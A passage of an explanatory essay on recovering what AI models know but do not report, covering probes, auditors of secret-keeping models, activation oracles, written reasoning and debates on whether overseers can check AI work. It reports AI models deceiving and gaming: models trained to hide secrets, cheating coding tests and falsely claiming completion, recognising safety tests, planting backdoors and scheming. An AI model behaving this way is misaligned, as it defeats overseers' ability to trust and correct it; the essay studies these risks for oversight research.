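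Gichoya and colleagues also cut the images into nine pieces, and in most cases the networks did nearly as well with one piece as with the whole image. When the team filtered out everything but fine detail, its radiologists could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays, yet the networks still performed well. Heat maps did not highlight any consistent region. The team concluded that it could not isolate any feature responsible for the networks' performance.

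The information about race is present almost everywhere in the images, so a teacher can't point to one place that shows it. A single mark in one corner would have been easy to find by covering it up. The networks may be adding up many faint differences, much like the 10,000 weak cues in the lease example. Race is also a social category, so there may be no single physical difference behind it.

Later researchers tried generating X-rays to make the difference visible, as others had done with mugshots. *Visualizing chest X-ray dataset biases using GANs* (2023) presents such images but leaves a thorough analysis of the racial differences to future work. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) applies a similar method to race in chest X-rays and sex in retinal photographs, and has experts examine the changes. It warns that traits such as smoking are hard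 to separate from associated diseases and living conditions, so a visible change may not be causal.

The cue matters because a model trained to diagnose disease could use race without the doctors using it noticing. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend recording patients' race where possible and comparing a model's performance across groups, which hospitals can do without finding the cue.

### Go after 2017

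Go is the longest and largest case of people learning from a model. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with moves that broke with long tradition. Its successor AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. At those ratings, the best human would expect to win fewer than one game in 1,600. After losing to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, the top-ranked player Ke Jie said no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go", as quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

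A free program of similar design became available that year. *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of professionals' moves had been fairly stable until then, but rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

This research also has something close to a control group in players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program. Shin and colleagues found that these players didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service could have affected the soldiers' practice in other ways, but the comparison makes it harder to attribute the other players' improvement to a general trend.

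What the players learned is less clear. Human moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more often in recent games than in older ones, and the match rate rose steeply after 2017. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that people copy the program's solutions and keep them. Shin and colleagues (2023) found that players also made more novel moves, and that after 2017 novelty was associated with better decisions. The programs may have led people to new ideas of their own, but a memorised opening from a program also looks new the first time a person plays it. Players can win more games by copying, but copying helps less in positions they have never studied.

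### What the learners had in common

The chess and Go players learned from a model's answers, with little or no explanation, and the eye doctors learned from a short list of signs. All of them could perceive what they were shown, since a grandmaster can follow a line of moves and anyone can see a dark ring. The X-ray researchers had nothing visible to show learners, and the eye doctors' training probably taught only the part of the difference that people could see.

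Each case also had an independent way to check what was taught. Hospital records listed the patients' sex, and games of chess and Go have winners. Without a second set of labelled photographs, the researchers in the retinal study would have taught nine signs, including four that the second set did not support, and the students would have had no way to tell which ones to ignore.

At the radioactive plant, the engineers could play technicians recordings of pumps alongside the model's estimates of the cracks. With enough practice, the technicians would probably agree with the model more often. But this agreement, which is also what the grandmasters' scores measured, would rise just as much if the model's "crack" quantity were really tracking worn bearings.

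The engineers would do better to train the technicians in an ordinary plant, on pumps they can open, and then have them listen to recordings from the sealed ones. The technicians would then have learned from real cracks. Their judgement might still fail to transfer to the sealed pumps, as a model's might, for example because radiation could change how a damaged pump sounds.

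## Reading a model's internal states and written reasoning

A technician who learns from the pump model's crack estimates also learns the model's mistakes. The engineers could instead look for information about the crack in the model's activations, which could work even if the model gave false answers or had no output for cracks. But they would have to find out which activations track the crack, and in the radioactive plant they have no measured cracks to compare the activations with.

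### Using consistency instead of correct answers

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to find which statements a language model internally represents as true, without using any correct answers. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, a pattern they expected few other features of the model's activations to follow.

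1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the word itself would be the most obvious difference.
4. Train a probe to turn the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true.

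The probe needs no labels because its loss depends only on its own two outputs. If p⁺ is the probability it gives to the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" text, the loss for one question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, which would give a loss of 0.25 per question, compared with only 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1.

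Across ten datasets and five language models, the probe averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's stayed above 82 percent. Most of the other models weren't misled, so the evidence that the probe resists misleading prompts comes mainly from this one model.

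Outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, so the method sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling was more accurate, which requires correct answers, though they also sketched a way to choose without them.

A more serious problem is that other properties besides truth have this kind of consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe that tracks it has the lowest possible loss. "The engineers would believe that this shaft is cracked" is one such property, so the loss can't distinguish an honest reporter from an evaluation simulator.

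The theorem doesn't establish which probe the training will find, so Farquhar and colleagues tested that too. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, then looked for the feature that separated positive reviews from negative ones. The probes were no better than chance at judging the reviews, and many had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's. Two standard methods for finding the main pattern in unlabelled data made the same mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from its simulation of somebody else's. Tests by Canavan and colleagues in 2026 support this, because a character's opinion misled newer methods too.

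### Models trained to answer wrongly

Labels on a few easy questions may be enough to avoid this problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" did. In the addition task, the mistake was to accept sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 41 + 32 = 83.

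The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob. The engineers would face the same two difficulties, harder questions and answers from the model that are no longer reliable. A probe that followed Bob's mistakes would have an AUC of 0.53, and one that read the truth as well as a probe could with Alice would have an AUC of 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering 75 percent of that gap. When the questions didn't get harder, it recovered 89 percent.

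When Alice is in the prompt, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either. Language models process text through a sequence of layers. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give.

Burns and colleagues' method recovered 54 percent when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when it learned from all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Its main advantage was supposed to be that it could learn from questions nobody can label.

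Mallen and colleagues also tried simply to detect that something was wrong. They recorded how probes behaved across all the layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new questions differed from that pattern. This measure separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUC of up to 0.95. The method wouldn't give the engineers the length of a crack, but it could warn them not to rely on an answer.

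These results are encouraging for engineers who train a probe on pumps they can open and then use it on sealed ones. However, each model learned to make mistakes during a short round of extra training that changed little of the network, so its earlier knowledge may have remained easy to find. Recovery averaged 56 percent across methods with this light training and 53 percent when the researchers retrained all the weights. A model that had given false answers throughout its training might store the truth in a form that is harder to find.

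*MechELK* (2026) adds causal tests intended to separate knowledge from accidental correlations. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive, a count that required already knowing the right answers.

### Auditing models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave an investigator more varied evidence than a probe's one number per question and measured how much it helped. They trained language models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One type of model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without stating it. Another followed instructions hidden in an encoded string, and a third gave advice suited to a user of one gender while claiming not to know the user's gender.

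The auditor was a smaller language model that had to guess the secret. In one condition it read only a conversation, and in others it also received information from inside the secret-keeping model. Some of this information came from the *logit lens*, which applies the network's final step to activations from a middle layer to produce a score for each possible next word. The highest-scoring words may reveal something that the finished answer leaves out. Another source was the features found by a sparse autoencoder.

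On ordinary conversations, internal information significantly raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. Information extracted the same way from a copy without the secret didn't help, except that the original model could already partly decode the hidden instructions. So the signal came mostly from the secret, not the tools.

The auditor did worse when the conversation consisted of a direct question and a refusal, especially with the secret word. A model can refuse to name a word without using the word in its computation, so the word may not show up in its activations. An overseer therefore has to examine a model while it is using the knowledge the overseer is looking for.

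A simpler technique that used only the model's outputs worked better. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With this technique and a similar one, in which the model wrote the user's next message, the auditor had success rates above 90 percent for the hidden instructions and the user's gender. Both worked less well for the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

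In an earlier draft of the study, internal access appeared to have a larger advantage. The training data for two of the three types contained only material about the secret, which left unusually clear traces in the activations. The advantage shrank when the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that secrets that arise over a long and varied training process could be even harder to find.

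### Translating activations into language

Probes need a separate round of training for each property, and a list of words from the logit lens needs interpretation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary English. They collected activations from a target model, inserted them into the oracle's own processing in place of a few words, and added a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" To insert a vector v where the oracle's own activations are h, they computed

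h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This keeps the direction of v and gives it the same length as h, so activations from different sources arrive at a comparable strength.

The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions the target had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words before or after a passage. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion weights took only 10 hours on one graphics processor.

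Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models. The oracles identified hidden instructions 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method of reading internal states. They found the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent. None of the oracles' training examples involved a model with a secret. But the oracles often guess wrongly, and because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, their guesses look the same as well-founded answers.

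### Whose knowledge is it?

A translator that is a language model may answer from what it learned in its own training. Suppose an engineer asks a translator whether the pump model represents a shaft as cracked. The translator could recover the sensor readings from the activations, use the fact that heavy vibration often comes from cracked shafts, and answer "yes". It would give the same answer even if the pump model did not represent cracks.

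Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that earlier tests couldn't rule this out. A typical test had the target read the name of a country and asked the translator for its currency. One language model that saw only the text answered 64 percent of such questions correctly, the same as a translator that read its activations. With another model, answering from the text alone scored 68 percent, against 61 percent for the translator.

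They then invented people with hobbies and favourite foods, and trained the target, the translator, or both on these facts. The table gives the range of accuracy across six kinds of fact for a translator that had also learned to answer questions about activations.

| Does the target know the facts? | Does the translator know them? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 15–33% |
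| No | Yes | 12–45% |

In the last row, the target had never encountered these people, so a faithful translator would have got nothing right. In the last two rows, each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses could account for some of the accuracy. The comparison still counts against the method, because the translator did no better with a target that knew the facts than with one that didn't.

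Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with oracles that had more varied training. They trained each oracle on activations from an ordinary model, then applied it to a copy that had since learned facts about 100 invented people, so the oracle could not have learned the facts itself. It was right about 14 percent of the time with the open models and 35 percent with Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5 percent for an open model without oracle training. So oracles can read some knowledge that only the target has, but they miss most of it. The target may be part of the difficulty, because copies that answered open-ended questions about these facts correctly more than 80 percent of the time were close to chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

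*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still says that oracles are hard to evaluate partly because they can reconstruct the input text. It proposes using activations from several layers and better training conversations, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better way of training on unlabelled text. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids a separate translator by training a second persona inside the model to report on it, partly because models in earlier work explained their own computations better than other models could. But a persona trained on reports that people can check could become an evaluation simulator for the same reasons as any other reporter.

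### What a model can report about itself

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it added two numbers didn't match the method it had used. The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel routes, one estimating the total and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, it gave the usual explanation for such an answer instead of the actual cause.

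*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, tries to identify which internal representations a model can put into words. Its tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how changes in the activations at one layer affect the words the model may output then or later. For layer ℓ it computes

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ, t</sub>,

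where h<sub>ℓ, t</sub> holds the activations at layer ℓ and word position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The derivative gives the effect of a small change in the first on the final layer. Averaging over 1,000 texts removes effects that are peculiar to one context. The researchers then convert the result into scores for individual words, as the logit lens does.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the text nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component of the activations with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar replacements worked in 70 percent of trials on 50 such questions. In at least those cases, the intermediate word was part of the reasoning, not just correlated with it.

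These reportable representations account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations. For a typical concept, only 6 to 7 percent of its representation was in the reportable part. Swapping that part put the replacement concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the reportable part to the small share of brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

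One experiment resembles Christiano's "last mile". The researchers gave the model passages with lines of similar length. When the model continued a passage, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the number of characters, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". They then replaced the lens components for numbers in the forties with the corresponding ones for the sixties. This changed the stated count to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

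So a model can use information in a form it isn't ready to report, and asking about that information can make it reportable. The character count is an easy case because people can ask for it by name and check the answer. The lens finds only directions that correspond to single words in the model's vocabulary, so it could easily miss a quantity such as "looseness" that mixes two human concepts. The researchers found that the unreportable part consists largely of grammatical details and bookkeeping, but they didn't rule out that it also contains information an overseer would want.

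The lens did reveal some things that matter for safety, including the words "secretly" and "trick" inside a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, and "fake" and "fictional" inside models during some safety tests. Removing the models' representations of being tested sometimes brought out hidden harmful behaviour.

### Reasoning written out in words

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering. People can read these steps without special tools, and the steps sometimes help the model reach its answer. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the reportable representations in Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer at once. They suggest that the written steps held information the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

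But the written steps may leave out what the model relied on. Cywiński and colleagues cite earlier findings that models exploited information they had received by accident, such as leaked test cases for a program, without disclosing it. A model can also reason without writing the steps down. Claude Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single step, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 appearing at successively later layers. The more reasoning a model can do without writing it down, the less its written reasoning may help people monitor it.

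If the pump model's written reasoning mentioned a crack, the engineers could look for evidence of one. If it didn't, they would learn little, because the forecast could be based on a pattern that is never put into words.

### Knowing what to look for

All of these tests used knowledge of what kind of fact the model was hiding. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor that the model had a secret word, followed an encoded instruction, or knew the user's gender, depending on the test. In the gender test, the auditor only had to choose between two answers. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each type of secret and used whichever worked better on a validation set. The probes for the quirky models were trained on correct answers to the same type of question.

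Karvonen and colleagues also ran a more open-ended test. They trained models to give a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investment tips, and subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's. They then asked the oracle only to describe what was happening in the text. An auditor using its replies typically identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance, but not that anything was wrong with the model. The auditor scored 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method, though it is unclear whether a higher score was possible, because most of these models behaved normally outside that subject. The subtraction also requires a copy of the model from before the change, which does not exist for something a model learned gradually over its whole training.

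The engineers at the radioactive plant would ask about cracks because they know that shafts crack. If radiation were weakening the metal in a way nobody had seen before, the pump model might have learned to forecast the resulting breakdowns, but the engineers would have no labelled examples for a probe and no reason to ask a translator the right question.

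## How much safety-relevant knowledge is out of reach

In experiments, each of the methods described so far recovered some of a model's knowledge and missed some. Researchers disagree about how much safety-relevant knowledge would stay hidden if overseers combined all of these methods. Nobody has measured this, and it isn't clear that anybody could for the most important questions.

### What a measurement would look like

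Take a list of safety questions. Let K be the number that the model could answer correctly from what it represents internally, and let R be the number of those answers that overseers can recover with the best procedure they can afford. The share out of reach is

U = 1 − R/K.

Questions that the model can't answer don't count, since no overseer can recover what isn't there.

Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers plant a hidden fault in half of 200 programs, which gives them an answer key for which ones are faulty. To estimate K, they train a probe on the model's activations, using a separate batch of programs with its own answer key. The probe classifies 180 of the 200 programs correctly. Colleagues without any answer key then use debate, decomposition and any other practical methods, and classify 150 correctly.

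Someone who knows *k* of the 200 yes-or-no answers and guesses the rest gets half of the guesses right on average, for a score of *k* + (200 − *k*)/2. A score of 180 therefore corresponds to 160 known answers, and a score of 150 to 100. If the model knows everything the colleagues know, U is 1 − 100/160, or 37.5 percent. Without the correction for guessing, it would be 30/180, or 17 percent.

This figure could be too high or too low. The colleagues tried only some procedures, and a better one would lower U. The probe may also have missed answers that the model represents in a complicated way, in which case the true U is higher.

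Suppose we add 200 questions without a key, such as whether each piece of software would withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. The model might know all 200 answers, and the colleagues might recover all of them or none, so U for the whole list could be anywhere from 60/360 to 260/360, or 17 to 72 percent. Assuming that 37.5 percent also holds for the new questions would be a guess, and probably an optimistic one, because somebody already knew how to answer the questions with keys.

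The closest existing measure may be the *discriminator-critique gap*, which *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) describes. A discriminator is a model trained to pick out flawed answers, and a critique is a model's written account of what is wrong with an answer. The gap consists of flaws that the discriminator detects but the critiques leave out. OpenAI's researchers found it surprisingly small, and then struggled to produce a clear example of the problem even with a code dataset they had made for the purpose. However, the gap didn't shrink as models got larger. Discriminators also learn from labels, so the gap covers only the kinds of flaw that people can label. Performance gap recovered, the measure used in the experiments with weak supervisors, has a similar limitation because it needs an answer key.

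*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper, suggests two sources of questions with known answers. The first is tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for anyone else, so non-experts can act as the overseer while experts supply the correct answers. The second is projects that finished after the model's training data ends. Either could give a real value of U for the questions it covers.

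### Sorting the questions

Even without a total, we can still ask which kinds of question are within reach. The classifications below are judgements about the best known method, and some are open to dispute.

| Question | Best known means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is this particular line of code a back door? | Direct checking | Somebody has to find the line first |
| Is the whole program free of sabotage? | Decomposition | Reviewers look for the kinds of sabotage they know about |
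| Is this argument sound? | Decomposition, if each step follows from earlier ones | Evidence that shares assumptions is hard to combine |
| Would the model act the same if it thought nobody was watching? | Only transfer | The model may recognise tests, and some situations are too dangerous to stage |
| Does this plan leave people in control in ten years? | None known | The answer comes too late to train on |

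**Sabotage.** If someone points to a suspicious line of code, engineers can test the attack on an isolated copy of the program. But a claim that the program contains no sabotage has to hold for every line and every combination of lines. The question is classed under decomposition because reviewers can divide the program among themselves, but the flaw may lie outside the parts they think to examine. Leike describes an AI system that plants a back door in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training. A reviewer who hadn't heard of this trick would approve the training code. Leike adds that when reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. These cases could justify moving the question down a row.

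Different people can judge the steps of a deductive argument separately, although a long argument may contain a flaw that no participant can find, as the debate experiments suggested. An argument from evidence is harder to judge in parts, because ten experiments may all depend on the same questionable assumption, and judging each one separately won't show how strongly they support the conclusion together.

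**Unobserved behaviour.** Engineers can stage situations that the model takes for real and directly check how it behaves in them. But the model may learn to recognise staged situations, and engineers can't stage the ones that matter most, such as a real chance to seize control of the company's computers. Charlie Griffin (2026) calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, because trying them could itself do the harm. Probes have the same problem, since they also rely on transfer from situations engineers can check to ones they can't.

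In a 2022 discussion, Christiano was fairly hopeful about this kind of transfer. He thought that if models do begin to behave well only to gain power later, there is a more than 50 percent chance that researchers can study this in the laboratory beforehand. The other participant expected laboratory methods to fail once models worked in richer environments. For example, tools for reading a model's weights won't find knowledge that the model keeps in notes on the internet.

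Waiting would show who is in control in ten years, but long after the decision had been made. We would have to rely on a model generalizing from shorter forecasts to longer ones, which Christiano thinks is unreliable. The question can be split into parts, such as who will own the computers and whether courts will still be able to enforce their rulings, but each part still needs a long-range judgement. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) groups futurism with philosophy as fields where people have to rely on thinking alone, and considers their record of reaching agreement in such fields much weaker than in ordinary science.

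People may also be unsure what they mean by "in control." It could mean that a government can switch the system off, or that voters still understand what they are voting on. Narrowing the question moves part of it to the top of the table. Engineers can check whether operators can shut the system down today by having them do it, but they would learn little from that test about a plan whose effects build up over years.

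### When missing knowledge becomes dangerous

Christiano doesn't regard every gap as a safety problem. He names three conditions under which inaccessible information becomes one.

1. People care about inaccessible facts, for instance about what is happening and not only what the cameras show.
2. Using such facts gives a competitive advantage. He imagines a company run entirely on easily measured targets. It would use up everything it didn't measure, including the quality of its code and the goodwill of its customers.
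3. Some AI systems can use these facts to gain influence for goals that conflict with human flourishing.

The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Nobody can train a system on whether humanity flourishes over the next century, but a system trained on its total reward over 50 minutes might extend that aim to 50 years. Christiano points out that a good outcome requires one particular quantity to be accessible, while danger requires only that some long-term goal be accessible. So even if U is only 5 percent, people could be badly placed if that 5 percent includes the answer to the ten-year question.

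In 2020, Christiano doubted that people could avoid the problem in the long run, whether because models didn't build up important inaccessible knowledge or for some other reason. But he didn't know how bad it would be or how early it would appear, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that someone would find a flaw in his informal argument. His position is hard to test against today's models because it is consistent with a small discriminator-critique gap in 2022 if the trouble comes later, and with a large one if it comes early.

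The reviewer of his post whose definition appeared earlier was more pessimistic, and thought safety and performance probably trade off against each other under any method. A system that aims to make paperclips can use everything it knows to reason directly about paperclips. A model trained by amplification instead reasons about what a person would conclude after a certain amount of thought, and loses some knowledge as a result. The reviewer expected any method of recovering that knowledge to add a new drawback or a new way for things to go wrong. This is a good reason to expect some tradeoff, but it doesn't show that the tradeoff must be large or that it can't keep shrinking.

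Leike accepts that there may be a loss in performance, sometimes called an alignment tax. Suppose a model writes fast code that relies on a guess that a certain number is prime, and it can give no evidence for the guess. An AI assistant points out the missing evidence, and the engineers replace the code with something slower. They do this whether or not the guess was right, so they are safe but can't use whatever information the model had. Leike thinks a system that does alignment research can tolerate a heavy alignment tax because it doesn't compete directly with less careful systems in a market. That seems right for research, but Christiano's second condition is about businesses and governments, which do have to compete.

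The reviewer hoped for a period, long enough to build defences, in which safe superhuman systems exist and dangerous ones don't. This plan could tolerate a permanent tax, but someone would have to prevent dangerous systems from appearing while the defences were built.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the optimism about oversight rests on the principle that evaluating something is easier than making it. Leike's examples include sports, where spectators who could never play at that level can see who is winning, and smartphones, which buyers can compare without knowing how to build one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds Sudoku and the code behind a large website, which takes a team years to write but which anyone can quickly see working. Leike said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the principle also holds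 for alignment research.

His best evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once had two committees judge the same papers. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5 percent of the time, so the observed agreement is about two-fifths of the way from chance to full agreement. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, since those who share a mistaken belief will agree about papers that rely on it. Leike grants that the evidence doesn't prove the principle for alignment research, but he reasonably argues that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, a human who solved the problem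 couldn't convince anyone else, so human research would be in trouble as well.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Christiano to this principle. He thinks that if he researched his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator at length, he would usually find a flaw that matters to him and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, makers have no reason to remove them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI systems to get results with the same kind of flaw. His main response to HCH, which delegates at every level, is "to run away screaming". He thinks there is almost no chance that Christiano is right about checking, but still a significant chance that AI systems will successfully do most alignment work.

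A reader who sides with Christiano replied that Wentworth was arguing against a different claim. Checking can be easier than producing and still be hard. Wentworth's refrigerator would count against the claim that checking is easier only if he could build a better one more easily than he could find the faults in his own.

The reply is correct about the claim but doesn't help an overseer much. If a safety analysis takes 1,000 hours to produce and 100 to check, checking is ten times faster, but an overseer with ten hours still can't do either. The crack lengths in the radioactive plant are a more extreme case, because the engineers couldn't check them however many hours they had.

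In an earlier online exchange, Wentworth gave a mathematical counterexample. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program stops. Christiano answered that an overseer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. If he asked for one that stops and couldn't tell whether the result did, he would send it back and ask for a clearer one. Wentworth was concerned about an opponent who looks for cases that fool the checker. He said reviewing papers seems easy because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and almost nobody would feel competent to do it if missing one meant death. Christiano replied that, with those stakes, nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating to AI systems requires only a meaningful chance of catching sabotage.

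Christiano also asked for an example of software with a vulnerability that people struggle to recognise even after it is pointed out. He had looked at entries to a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once shown it. Wentworth answered that people would mostly not notice such examples if they existed. Christiano thought one could still look for cases that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and carry out the attack to settle whether the vulnerability is real.

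A commenter on Wentworth's later post made a distinction that explains part of the disagreement. Some outputs leave the reviewer unsure, while others look fine to a reviewer who has overlooked something. Christiano's rule of sending back whatever is unclear deals with the first kind, but it also discards anything the model knows and can't justify. It does nothing about the second kind. Christiano's approach is fairly safe even when U is large if outputs of the second kind are rare, as the commenter believed, but not if training makes them common.

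### Work that looks right

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training will make them common. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, and each generation helps to show that the next is safe. Each time, this produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely it is that the new agent isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that none of the agents doing the research is scheming, and ask whether the assessment could still be badly wrong.

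The argument depends on what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is crisp if it has a clear standard of success, as proving a theorem does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define one. On hard-to-supervise tasks, people make systematic errors, so adding reviewers with the same blind spot won't help. Bowkis and colleagues put much of alignment research in this group, because researchers have to use honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models to infer how a model will behave when it matters.

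Training could make this worse. Suppose an agent's safety reports contain 100 kinds of mistake, and reviewers notice 95 of them. Training penalises those 95 until they disappear. The reports are now much better, but reviewers catch none of the five kinds that remain, so they can no longer use their record to estimate how many mistakes are left.

Combining correct results can also go wrong. Say ten papers each double the odds that a new model is not scheming, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is scheming is about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10 percent chance of being false, and provide no evidence if it is false. The chance of scheming is then about 5 percent, roughly fifty times higher. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods of decomposition have no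 satisfactory way to handle this. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, had raised a similar problem about learning the prior.

Scientists in other fields also make systematic mistakes. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. They were able to correct their mistake after decades, but someone who wrongly judges a powerful AI system safe might not get the chance.

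The paper makes an argument about what could happen but doesn't measure how often mistakes go undetected. Its evidence from current models is limited to mistakes that people caught. It reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These figures show that training on human approval leaves serious faults, but not how many faults went unnoticed. That people found these faults is mild evidence that reviewers still catch a good deal.

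Leike, who now works at Anthropic, accepts part of the diagnosis. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite focusing on them for much of 2025, possibly because the tasks they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. He also says that alignment is still in "easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the public version of a document written for Anthropic staff, also says that most current models are fairly well aligned.

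Yet Leike is more optimistic than he was in 2022. He thinks people only have to build a system that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take it over, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He thinks they can check its work because it is in their own field. Where judgement is hard to train, he would have models try many ideas and then replicate the interesting findings.

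A commenter objected that researchers correct each other because they make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model will tend to make the same ones, so replication by the same model wouldn't reveal them. The commenter added that research involves judgement calls at every stage, including what to plot, so nobody can separate them out for special review. Leike agreed that correlated mistakes are a worry, but he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and thought that most of the small judgement calls matter little. Bowkis and colleagues would presumably answer that nobody knows which ones matter.

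Carlsmith takes a position between these two. He expects people to evaluate experimental alignment research about as well as they have evaluated other science, which is well, but to have more trouble with conceptual work. He hopes automated experimenters can help test and improve the systems that later do the conceptual work.

### Observations that would favour each side

Researchers could repeat the experiment with planted faults on each new generation of models, keeping the overseers' budget fixed. If U stays small as the models improve, Leike's view gains support. If U rises even though overseers get better tools, Christiano's long-run worry starts to look near-term. A constant gap, which Leike reported in 2022, is harder to interpret, because the same percentage amounts to more knowledge out of reach when models know more.

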